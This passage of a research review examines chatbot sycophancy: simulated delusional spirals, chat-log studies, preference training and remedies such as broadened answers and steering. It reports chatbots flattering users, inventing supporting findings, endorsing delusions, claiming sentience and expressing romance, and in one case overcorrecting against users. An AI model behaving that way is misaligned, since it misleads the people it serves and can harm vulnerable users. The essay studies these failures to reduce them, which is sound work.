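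By the same reasoning, an opposing chatbot should have led people to ask more about the other side, but it lowered the excess by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Some people may have followed up on the opposing arguments while others looked for a rebuttal. Similarly, in the preprint on political questions to ChatGPT, replies that people disagreed with made them seek more support for their own views.

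People were also worse at noticing bias in a chatbot that agreed with them. On a scale where 3 meant unbiased and higher numbers meant biased in the person's favour, they rated the agreeing chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the opposing chatbot 2.64, clearly different from the neutral one. Their opinions on the topic barely changed. With the agreeing chatbot, they moved 0.27 points further towards their own side on a six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral group was just short of statistical significance.

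### A simulated conversation of 100 rounds

Three or four queries are too few to show where such a loop ends up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* follows a simulated user for 100 rounds instead. She wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

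1. She states one of the claims. The more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it: if she is 70 per cent sure of it, she states it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two findings. Each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the true claim and a 40 per cent chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one finding. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the claim she stated, inventing a finding if necessary.
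4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Because she trusts the chatbot, each report multiplies her odds on the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she has heard 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one, her odds on the false claim are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. Her confidence is then above 99 per cent, the paper's threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

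The paper gives a rate close to zero for a chatbot that is always impartial and 50 per cent for one that is always sycophantic. The other figures in the table are approximate calculations from the rules above.

| Chatbot | Users who become 99% sure of the false claim |
|---|---|
| Always impartial | under 1% |
| Sycophantic in half its replies | about 31% |
| Sycophantic in every reply | 50% |
| Reports random inventions, whatever she believes | about 23% |
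| Reports the true finding that best fits her claim | about 15% |

Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with one that invents its reports at random separates the effect of sycophancy from that of unreliability. The random chatbot's reports also carry no information about vaccines, but they favour each claim equally often, so the user's belief wanders and only sometimes crosses the threshold within 100 rounds. With a sycophantic chatbot, a user who happens to drift towards the false claim states it more often and so hears more in its favour. In the paper's simulations, the sycophantic chatbot caused more spirals than the random one at every level of sycophancy above zero.

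When the chatbot is fully sycophantic, its answers give users no information about vaccines, so as many users become sure of the truth as of the falsehood. Their average belief stays at 50 per cent, although nearly all of them become certain one way or the other. Batista and Griffiths' result about groups is similar.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most relevant to everyday use, since that chatbot never states anything false. It draws two findings, and if either fits her claim, it reports that one.

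The result depends heavily on the user's assumption that the findings are a fair sample. The paper therefore also simulates a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out from its replies how sycophantic it is. She spirals much less often, but when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies are sycophantic, she is still more likely to spiral than a user with an impartial chatbot. Her risk falls at higher levels because constant agreement is easy to spot. She finds it harder to detect sycophancy when the chatbot selects true findings than when it invents them.

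Other assumptions make the loop stronger than it would be for most people. The simulated user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, and she states an opinion in every round, which few people did in the German survey of political prompts. The paper cites a benchmark to suggest that real models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but the benchmark measures how often models give way to a user, not how often they select evidence to please her. The simulation shows that a perfectly logical person could spiral, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

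### Coding 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Many came through a support group, and journalists referred others. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

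The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to have feelings. A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. On a test sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters 78 per cent of the time. Its kappa was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. Agreement was much worse for some codes, with a kappa of only 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

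Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Moore and colleagues also count most chatbot messages as sycophantic, giving the share as over 80 per cent in one passage and over 70 per cent in another. Their category of sycophancy is much broader than accommodation. It includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36 per cent of their messages and can do without agreeing with the user.

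Some behaviours tended to follow others within three messages:

- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.
- After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply sentience and 1.5 times as likely to express romantic interest.

After messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was also more than twice as long, on average, as after messages without it.

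These figures cover only what came after a user's message, so users can appear to lead even where the chatbot did. The chatbot may have invited the declaration of love a few messages earlier. A shared topic would produce the same pattern, since both sides send romantic messages in a romantic role-play, whoever proposed it. Conversations with expressions of affection may be longer because affection keeps people talking, or because people who are already absorbed are more likely to express it.

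The sample makes it even harder to identify a cause, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone who spent an evening with a flattering chatbot, briefly believed she had refuted Einstein and changed her mind the next morning would not be among the 19. If flattery is just as common in conversations that end harmlessly, its presence in these logs is little evidence of its effect.

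### Does the chatbot influence the user?

Several of the same researchers then tried to work out who was influencing whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used messages from 19 people's logs to predict whether the next message would endorse a delusion. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely. Its influence after *t* turns is proportional to *βe^(−λt)*, where *β* is the strength of the influence and *λ* is the rate at which it fades.

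One version of the statistical model lets users and chatbots influence each other, and another gives chatbots no influence on users. The first fitted the data significantly better, but with 390,447 messages even a slight improvement would be statistically significant. Leaving out the chatbots' influence on users worsened the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by only about 1 per cent.

The table gives the estimates in log-odds. An average of 0.38 means that the accumulated influence of earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and an average of 1.09 means that it multiplied them by about 3.

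| Influence | Strength (*β*) | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message influences the chatbot strongly but briefly. The chatbot's influence on the user starts weaker but becomes the stronger of the two after about two turns. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself is the largest. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

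If that is right, an audit that opens a new conversation for every question misses the main process. The chatbot's first concession may be accommodation, but later ones could come from staying consistent with its own replies, even if the user says nothing more about her beliefs. The same process may explain some of the hedging that Bisbee and colleagues found at the end of their simulated conversations.

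However, the chatbot's influence on itself fades at almost the same rate as the user's influence on themselves. The chatbot's average influence on itself is larger mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages, while users did so in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The statistical model does not explain why the chatbots produced so many of these messages.

The labelling method could also create some of the apparent influence. The model that labelled each message was given the three messages before it, so it may have labelled a user's ambiguous reply as delusional because the chatbot's previous message was delusional. That would make chatbots appear to influence users over the same short distances at which the estimates find an effect.

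Mehta and colleagues describe their method as a test of Granger causality, meaning whether one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. They state that this doesn't prove causation, since something unmeasured could drive both. For example, a user who sleeps badly for a week might write stranger messages and also steer the chatbot towards stranger subjects. It would be unethical to test for causation by assigning people chatbots that do or don't encourage delusions.

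Researchers can run such experiments on milder beliefs. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, registered a trial in which people discuss their political views with an AI interviewer and then predict future events with help from an AI assistant. The trial randomly assigns whether the assistant has access to the interview. It compares the assistants' predictions and people's later beliefs between the two groups, so it covers two steps of the loop.

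### Why people go back to agreeable chatbots

Users and models also influence each other between conversations, but more slowly. If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, they will return to those chatbots and rate their replies highly, and developers may train the next model on those ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the preference in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read a reply that either took their side or found them at fault. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

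Among those 800, people with the approving chatbot rated its replies about 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 points higher. They were also 1.0 points more convinced that they had been in the right, and 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Many people described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair".

The other chatbot was rather harsh, though. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), it had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not that they prefer it to a fair assessment.

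*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25 and 20 per cent, but it doesn't show which got the larger share.

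People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked users which chatbot they liked talking to would therefore get different ratings from one who asked which helped them more.

But 45 per cent did not share this preference and picked another chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of users' online discussions of ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5 per cent of them. Other users defended sycophancy, including one who wrote as a mental health professional.

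Even without more training, these preferences could increase the number of confirming answers. If people who like agreement move to the most agreeable chatbot, it will have a larger share of conversations. This is selective exposure in the choice of chatbot, before the user asks anything. An auditor would correctly find that the chatbot accommodates its users, although some of them chose it for that reason.

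### From ratings to a trained habit

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to give every reply a score, *r*. The standard method assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Suppose two replies are equally accurate, and raters choose the more agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. The agreeable reply then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training raises the probability of high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The strength of this penalty is *β* (a different quantity from the *β* above). If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by *e*^(0.2/*β*).

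With *β* = 1, a model that used to give the two replies equally often would give the agreeable one 55 per cent of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With *β* = 0.1, that figure would be 88 per cent. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, and the developer controls how strong by setting *β*.

Evidence that ratings reward agreement goes back at least to 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analysed the human choices used to train early assistants. They found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Those assistants have long since been replaced, and the analysis did not show how much training on these choices changed their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for users' satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but their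 experiments measured only users' satisfaction.

Parikh's more recent comparison of OLMo checkpoints tests the effect of preference training more directly. Before preference training, a user's stated choice already raised the model's agreement nearly half as much as it did afterwards. Preference training therefore seems to amplify accommodation without being its only source.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. The company later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. The update combined several changes, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows the slower loop operating in a commercial product whose developer wasn't trying to make it flattering.

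### Whose share is a habit learned from users?

If users taught the model to agree, one could argue that its accommodation should count toward the users' share. On this view, the developer is like a newspaper that prints what its readers buy, and the model shouldn't be blamed for confirming answers because it only reflects what users want.

This argument treats different groups of "users" as if they were the same people. The woman asking about coffee may never have rated a reply. The ratings may have come from paid raters, or from strangers who gave a thumbs-up to advice about a quarrel. When the model tells her what she wants to hear about coffee, it applies those raters' preference to her.

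The coffee drinker may not even share the majority's preference for agreeable replies. In the invented example, 45 per cent of raters preferred the less agreeable reply, yet with *β* = 0.1 everyone gets the agreeable one 88 per cent of the time. She sees only her own answer, whereas a newspaper's dissatisfied readers can see what it prints for everyone else.

The developer also decides what to ask the raters, whether to have experts check the facts, and how strongly to train the model towards high scores. Two companies could start from the same ratings and end up with chatbots that accommodate users to very different degrees.

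Learned accommodation should therefore count toward the model's share of a particular conversation. If the same woman typed the same words to a model trained differently, she would get a different answer, and a fixed-query design measures that difference. How the model acquired the habit is a separate question, which involves many people's ratings and a company's decisions over months or years.

The case changes if a chatbot learns from one person's ratings. Suppose the coffee drinker gives a thumbs-down to every reply that mentions insomnia, and the chatbot stops mentioning it to her. She has then helped produce the slant, much as she would by asking only about benefits. But she may have rated those replies down only because she already knew about insomnia, and unlike the word "benefits", her old ratings don't appear in her question.

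## What each share implies for reducing confirming answers

The easiest remedies require more effort from users and no changes to the chatbot. They would make the most sense if most confirming answers came from the way people phrase their questions. Leung and Urminsky tested two of them on people searching Google about caffeine, and found that one had no effect and the other solved about half of the problem.

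### Searching again, or imagining the opposite search

In Study 6, 130 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and searched with a term of their own. A random half then searched again, which gave them a chance to correct for one-sided first results. Everyone then gave a final rating. The correlation between initial and final beliefs was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one. The study was small, so the difference may be chance. But a large benefit is unlikely, because even allowing for sampling error, a second search could have lowered the correlation to about 0.5 at best.

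Study 7 assigned 431 people to search for either "caffeine health benefits" or "caffeine health risks" and asked them how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite term. Half were asked after they had rated their beliefs, when the question could no longer affect the rating. Their ratings averaged 5.16 for the benefits search and 3.49 for the risks search, a gap of 1.67 points. The other half were asked before they searched, and their ratings averaged 4.76 and 3.89, a gap of 0.87 points.

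The question didn't improve anyone's query, because people still had to use the assigned term. They presumably allowed for the results showing only one side, which Batista and Griffiths' ideal reasoner fails to do. Some may also have guessed that the researchers considered their search one-sided, and moderated their ratings accordingly.

On the earlier rough estimate, people's own wording moves the average caffeine searcher only about 0.05 points towards her existing view. Asking everyone to imagine the opposite search would halve that effect, reducing it by less than 0.03 points per person. For a person who has just typed a one-sided query, it might reduce the effect by 0.4 points. It would therefore make more sense to show the question only after a one-sided query than to show it to every user.

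### Training and warnings

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) whether people can learn to avoid confirming answers by changing how they prompt. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone saw a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for clear prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out, ask for criticism and request evidence.

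After the specialised training, the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it were about three quarters lower than in the control group. But it still recommended the user's wrong items about as often as before, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. This makes sense if models pick up whatever the prompt contains, because a user can leave out the words "I'm sure" but has to reveal her ranking to discuss it.

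Reminders during a search also affected people's questions on one topic but not another. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) gave 146 people an AI search tool, and some of them also got a panel that suggested checking a source, asking a follow-up question or considering a missing perspective. When the topic was whether students should be allowed music during exams, people with the panel asked 9.3 questions on average, compared with 6.0 for people without it. When the topic was whether to ban social media for under-16s, both groups asked about 7.4. The social media ban was more controversial and more familiar, so the reminders had less effect where people probably had firmer opinions.

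The questions about music were also more varied with the panel, but the researchers measured variety by how much the questions differed in meaning, so quite different questions could still all favour the same side. People with the panel also became more confident in their judgements, which is good only if those judgements improved.

A warning requires less of the user than training does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again (by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations). But the banner had no detectable effect on how right they thought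 they had been or on their willingness to make amends.

A small benefit remains possible. The estimate for people's belief that they were right is compatible with a reduction of up to 0.19 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. A reduction of that size would still leave most of the influence in place.

Warnings worked much better in the simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, where a user who knew about sycophancy could infer from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. Real users seem to be poor at this. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who used two chatbots for problem-solving, the vast majority couldn't tell the chatbots' response styles apart. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that pushes against them. *A light-touch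 AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped when people received it before conversations in which a model tried to change their views.

### Broadened answers to people's own questions

If literal answering is a large part of the problem, a developer can change the answers without changing people's questions. Leung and Urminsky tested this in Studies 8a to 9b by having people write their own queries and secretly varying the breadth of the results. In the table, higher numbers mean a more favourable view of caffeine, or of how thinking abilities change with age.

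| Study | People | Broadened version | Average belief, ordinary or narrow version | Average belief, broadened version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b (age) | 770 | Search results for both positive and negative views | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| 9a (caffeine) | 193 | Results for the person's own term, alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits" | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b (age) | 793 | Chatbot told to give pros, cons and several perspectives | 3.40 | 3.98 |

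In Study 9b, ChatGPT answered each person's own question in about 250 words. The instructions for the narrow version were to give the most relevant and accurate answer in bullet points, and those for the broad version were to be balanced. Beliefs differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between the two versions, which is a lot for a change of instructions that users never saw. People rated the two versions about equally useful and relevant.

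However, these averages don't directly show that the answers had become less confirming. Confirming answers make optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic, so removing them should bring the two groups closer together but might not change the overall average at all. Study 4 came closer to measuring this by comparing how strongly earlier beliefs predicted later ones.

The averages in Studies 8a to 9b probably moved because people's own searches tended to lean the same way. In Study 8a (333 participants), people who saw results for their own caffeine terms ended up about as negative as those who saw results for "caffeine health risks". The most common caffeine searches on Google also returned mainly negative material. Broadening corrected a lean that many searchers shared, whether or not it matched each person's prior beliefs.

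A move from 3.40 to 3.98 doesn't prove that people became more accurate. Some mental abilities decline with age, while others, such as vocabulary, hold up well, so it's hard to say which average is nearer the truth. A chatbot told to list the pros of ageing will list some even if they are weak. To test accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, like the tax problems that Conlon and Schwardmann used.

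The gain for a real product may also be smaller than in Study 9b, because the study's comparison chatbot was told to focus on relevance. A current chatbot that already presents the other side without being asked is answering less literally, so it has less room to improve.

### Rewriting the query

A search tool can also change a one-sided query before answering it. Bing's AI search sometimes did this in Leung and Urminsky's study, for example by turning "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction".

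If a system silently rewrites a question, a user who meant exactly what she typed won't know that it has changed. Leung and Urminsky suggest a "Search Broadly" button instead, and 84 per cent of 101 people said they would be interested in using one. The button lets users choose, but those who don't realise that their question is slanted have no reason to press it, and Study 6 suggests that many people don't realise this.

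Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, try to cancel the lean inside the model. They start from pairs of prompts such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?" and the same question with "challenges" in place of "supports". They record the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for each prompt, then average the differences between paired prompts to get a direction, *v*. While the model answers a new question, they add *αv* to its activations. The sign of *α* determines which way this pushes the answer.

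They can't know in advance which way a question leans or how strongly, so they run several values of *α* and combine the outputs, weighting them according to the question. They report that this consistently reduced the bias and made the model less sensitive to phrasing. Their tests use questions with correct answers, unlike Studies 8a to 9b.

This method requires access to the model's internals, and it could remove helpful influence as well as harmful influence. On this account, a question that presumes something true, such as "Which studies confirm that MSG is safe?", steers the model towards the right answer, and a model that ignored phrasing would lose that help.

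### Turning statements into questions

Remedies for accommodation have to address what the user reveals about her beliefs, and the neatest is to remove her opinion from the prompt. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, ranging from a plain assertion to one with the phrase "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

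Questions scored near zero, while statements scored higher, especially those that expressed a belief or conviction. The researchers then told the models to turn each statement into a question before answering. They also tried having one model write the question and another, which never saw the statement, answer it. The last column of the table converts their estimates into odds.

| Instruction | Estimated sycophancy (log-odds) | Odds of a higher score, relative to no remedy |
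|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 1 |
| Answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turn the statement into a question, then answer | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Answer a question that another model wrote from the statement | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Users can rephrase their own statements as questions, typing "Is coffee good for me?" instead of "I'm sure coffee is good for me." But this remedy does almost nothing about literal answering, since a request for coffee's health benefits is already a question.

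The experiment also can't show what happens to users who are right, because Dubois and colleagues chose topics without a clear answer. They say someone still needs to test whether the replies stay factually accurate. They also warn that automatic rewriting could change what a person meant, particularly in medical questions. If a woman writes "I'm pregnant, and I'm sure two cups a day is fine", a careless rewrite would be "Are two cups of coffee a day fine?" The two-model version, which reduced sycophancy most, would be the worst at recovering from this mistake, because the mention of pregnancy never reaches the model that answers.

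### Asking what the model would say to the opposite user

A model can keep the user's opinion in view and still check whether it is leaning on it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure this leaning by suggesting opposite answers to the same question:

*S* = log₁₀ [ (*P*(yes | user suggests yes) + *τ*) / (*P*(yes | user suggests no) + *τ*) ]

Here *P* is the share of questions to which the model says yes, and *τ* is one millionth, included only to avoid dividing by zero. If the model says yes 60 per cent of the time to users who suggest yes and 6 per cent to users who suggest no, *S* is 1. A model that ignores the suggestion scores 0, and one that goes against it scores below 0.

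Very high scores should be read with care because their size depends on the choice of *τ*. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 on one test, which corresponds to choosing an option 93 per cent of the time when the user recommended it and never when the user rejected it. That difference is extreme, but the score would have been about 3 with a *τ* of a thousandth.

The remedy is to show the model ten worked examples before the real question. In each example, the model notes what the user suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, states the answer it would give if it ignored the user, and then decides on a final answer. In Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced *S* for users who sounded certain from 1.40 to 0.02. Before the remedy, the model was 25 times as likely to say yes when the user confidently suggested yes as when the user confidently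 suggested no. Afterwards, it was about equally likely to say yes in both cases.

Simply telling models not to be sycophantic was much less effective. It helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and it helped least when users sounded most certain. Even the worked examples made Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrect. Its score for confident users was −0.37, meaning it said yes less than half as often when the user was certain the answer was yes as when the user was certain it was no.

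Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence under their remedy. When they gave it actual evidence for or against a claim, its answers still changed accordingly. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one model, and debate questions have no agreed answers, so it couldn't show whether the remedy made answers worse for users whose beliefs were correct. Liu and colleagues could check this because they used factual questions, which were in Chinese. They found that an instruction not to accommodate users also reduced the number of correct answers given to users who were right.

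Other instructions have worked well on narrower problems. Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) cites Georgia Tech simulations in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent. Telling search agents to look for opposing evidence recovered much of the accuracy that some models had lost to a wrong guess. But Xiao and Yu found that it made one model worse, so developers can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

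### Training the habit out

Instructions take up space in every prompt and may lose their effect in long conversations, so developers also try to change the model itself. Anthropic describes doing this for relationship advice. It first identified how people push Claude into agreement, for instance by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then built artificial conversations around these patterns, had Claude write two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's statement of how the model should behave. It tested the new model on real conversations that people had shared as feedback.

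Training on these patterns should help with accommodation under pressure, but not with literal answering. A model can also stop agreeing without becoming more helpful. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines a method that trains a model on prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour, in the hope that it won't behave that way unprompted. On arithmetic questions where the user asserted something false, models trained this way rarely gave the correct answer. A developer who measures only how often the model agrees with false claims would count a vague or evasive reply as a success.

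### Limits on memory

Memory is the easiest cue to control, because the developer decides what goes into the prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Related conversation with no profile added about 2 points. The study suggests summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction.

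Leaving out all stored memories would also discard useful information. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that accurate beliefs stored by memory systems could steer models towards correct answers about as readily as wrong ones misled them. Sycophancy also depended on what else the memory contained. With one system, Zep, sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8 per cent after earlier conversations in which the assistant had gone along with the user's mistake, but 15.7 per cent after ones in which it had objected. When the user had admitted the mistake, sycophancy fell sharply in every system.

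A chatbot that stores "thinks coffee is healthy" might do less harm if it also stored the fact that it had disagreed. A developer could go further and store facts about the user, such as a pregnancy, but not the user's opinions. The model could still infer some opinions from those facts, but it would have the ones that should change its answer. Jain and colleagues favour using the information a model has to introduce views the user hasn't considered.

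### What the remedies cost

Broad answers can mislead when the evidence is one-sided. Someone who asks about the health risks of smoking shouldn't get a matching list of benefits. Leung and Urminsky raise the same problem for searches on subjects full of misinformation, such as where Barack Obama was born. Broader results would dilute the false claims for some people but expose other people to them.

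A developer can avoid some of this by aiming to match the answer a neutral question would get, rather than giving each side half the space. If a neutral question about smoking gets a reply that is 98 per cent risks, a question about its benefits should too, apart from the part that addresses what the person specifically asked. This relies on the neutral answer being sound. If the model is already biased on a subject, broadening its answers will spread that bias to everyone who asks a directional question.

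For simple facts, a broader answer gets in the way. Some people, such as the student preparing for a debate, also deliberately want one side. When a question's purpose is unclear, the chatbot can answer it and then add a short paragraph on the other side, because omitting that paragraph could hurt the coffee drinker more than a few extra seconds of reading would inconvenience the student.

Reducing accommodation can also make a model stubborn. Shapira and colleagues found that models which deferred less to users also tended to resist credible sources. Whether less deference is worthwhile depends on who is usually right when the user and the model disagree. Suppose the model is right in 60 per cent of disagreements and the user in 30 per cent. A model that keeps its answer will then be right twice as often as one that gives way. For a heart specialist asking about heart drugs, the figures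 might be reversed, and the same firmness would make the answers she receives worse.

Users may not welcome these changes. Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but those with the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Users may accept a chatbot that adds missing information more readily than one that disagrees with them, since people in Study 9b rated the broad answers as highly as the narrow ones.

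### One team's diagnosis

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for health questions and wants to know which way of reducing confirming answers to try. All the numbers here are invented. Its team picks 40 subjects on which the evidence is mixed. For each subject, they write a neutral question, a directional question for each side and a belief cue for each side. They collect 200 replies for every cell of the table and calculate the percentage of points that favour the user's side. Both sides of every subject are used equally, so the model's own leanings cancel out and the neutral cell comes to 50%.

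| | No belief cue | Belief cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral query | 50 | 53 |
| Directional query | 78 | 80 |

The wording effect is 28 points and the cue effect is 3. The interaction is −1, which could easily be due to chance if scores vary by about 10 points between replies. For a user who states her belief and asks a one-sided question, eliminating accommodation would lower the score from 80 to 78, and fully broadening the answers would lower it to 53.

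Before deciding, the team checks how often each case comes up. They survey some users about their health beliefs and, with permission, track their questions over the following weeks. A quarter of the questions are directional, and 70 per cent of these lean towards the user's belief. Wording therefore adds 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 28 = 2.8 points to the average answer. Belief cues appear in a tenth of conversations and add 0.3 points. Directional wording has a larger effect than belief cues and is more common, so literal answering is the better target.

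They instruct the model to answer a one-sided question first and then give the most important points on the other side, unless the user wants a simple fact or has deliberately asked for one side. When they rerun the test, the directional cells fall to 60 and 62 and the neutral ones don't change. But on a separate set of questions with lopsided evidence, the model now mentions supposed benefits of smoking. They change the instruction to give the other side only as much space as it would get in answer to a neutral question, and the model stops doing this.

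They also test factual questions with users who are right and users who are wrong, and accuracy hasn't changed for either group. An instruction to distrust the user's opinions might well have failed this test, while reducing confirming answers by at most 0.3 points.

Six months later, the company adds memory, and the team repeats the test. A neutral question now scores 62 when the user's profile contains a relevant belief, as it does in 80 per cent of conversations. Memory therefore adds 9.6 points to the average answer, while wording, after the earlier fix, adds only 1. More breadth would be the wrong response, since the questions behind the increase are already neutral.

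The team then attributes the belief in the profile to a stranger instead of the user, and the score barely drops, to 60. Most of the effect comes from the claim being in the prompt, whoever holds it, so training the model to defer less to its user would probably also make it less responsive to a pasted letter from a doctor. For factual questions, the team decides to keep allergies, medicines and pregnancies in the profile but remove opinions. They then release the change to a random half of the users who have agreed to take part, and survey both halves' beliefs before and after to see whether people who started with opposing beliefs end up closer.
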